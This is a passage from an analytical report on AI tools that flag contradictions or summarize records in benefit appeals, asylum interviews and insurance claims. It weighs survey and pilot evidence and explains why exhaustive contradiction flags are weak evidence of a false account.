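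The SSA Office of the Inspector General also surveyed staff, and 274 of those who replied had used Insight. About 74% found its flags useful and 80% found them accurate. Among appeals staff, 75 of 204 said Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower, but among hearing office staff, only 7 of 70 said faster and 16 said slower. One user pointed out that most of the feedback arrived after the draft was finished, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of it. An insurer could avoid some of this rewriting by running the conflict check before the AI writes its summary.

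### Contradictions in asylum claims

Asylum applicants often have little evidence beyond their own account. Officials therefore compare what an applicant said at different times and may treat contradictions as a sign that the account is false.

Honest people contradict themselves too. Someone who describes the same event twice will often change minor details, especially dates and the order of events. Traumatic memories can be patchy, and distress or shame may keep a person from mentioning something until a later interview. A different interpreter or a differently worded question can also change the answer.

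A contradiction is evidence of a false account only to the extent that false accounts contain more of them:

odds after = odds before × (share of false accounts with a contradiction ÷ share of honest accounts with one)

In an invented example, an official thinks an account is equally likely to be false or honest, and a careful reader would find a contradiction in 60% of false accounts and 40% of honest ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that the account is false by 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If software instead compares every detail and finds at least one contradiction in 98% of false accounts and 95% of honest ones, a flag raises the odds by only 3%, and the probability goes from 50% to 51%. A flag becomes weaker evidence as the check becomes more thorough. An official used to contradictions found by human readers could easily give the software's flags too much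 weight.

The number and importance of the contradictions might still be informative, but someone would first have to measure how many appear in accounts known to be true. Until then, a flag should show each of the applicant's statements with the question asked and the interview date, but no credibility score. It should also prompt the official to ask the applicant about the difference before deciding.

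### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's Home Office has tested a tool that summarizes asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The summaries could hide or create contradictions, although the tool does not look for them. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports on two pilots in 2024, in which decision-makers logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without.

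Those with summaries spent 23 fewer minutes (32%) reviewing transcripts. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results in both groups. The report doesn't give the sample size, so a real difference in quality could have gone undetected. It also doesn't mention random assignment to the groups.

More importantly, technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The result on quality therefore applies to summaries that a person had already checked.

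The designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some users said this limited the time they saved. The missing references would also make errors harder to catch, since an official who doubted a date would have to search the transcript for it. In a survey with only 26 replies, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the people interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but there were only 11 of them, and people are not always aware of such influence.

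The responsible minister told Parliament in April that officials must still read all the evidence in each claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). How well this protects applicants depends on whether officials still read closely once they have a summary, but the evaluation measured only how long they spent. According to an undated government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, the tool was not yet in operational use. By June 2026, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from a digital rights group and a London university, described the Home Office as using it in casework and argued that this could be unlawful.

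An error in an AI summary could harm an applicant by creating a false contradiction, a risk that the evaluation didn't test. Suppose an applicant said in both interviews that soldiers came to the house in May, but the AI summary of the second interview gives March. A conflict check that compared the first transcript with that summary would report a contradiction. The AI scribe's mix-up of a mother and a grandmother is the same kind of summary error. A check on anyone's testimony should therefore compare the original transcripts, or the recordings if the translation is in doubt.

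### From medicine lists to claim files

The disappointing hospital results on injuries may not carry over to claims. Many discrepancies between medicine lists are harmless, but the date in the injury claim determines whether the policy applies. A check that mainly reports conflicts like this could change more outcomes than comparing medicine lists does. If it also reported every misspelled name and rounded figure, the results would be closer to the hospitals', with far fewer discrepancies but little change in decisions.

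Hospitals also have an easier comparison to make. RightRx started from pharmacy payment records, which had the correct drug in every case in an earlier validation study. These records list over 40% more medicines than emergency department records. Every entry has a drug and a dose, so the software can match entries between lists. An insurer has no comparable record for checking the date of an injury. A model could extract the dates from each document into a table, but it might leave some out, as with the medicine lists.

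Claims also have fewer safeguards after the decision. A pharmacist may notice that a patient's usual heart drug is missing from a new prescription. A worker whose claim is wrongly refused can appeal and point to the document that the reviewer missed, but nobody has a reason to complain when the insurer wrongly pays a claim, as it might by accepting 13 March. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that went against workers, so to judge its conflict check, an insurer also needs to recheck a random sample of the claims it paid.
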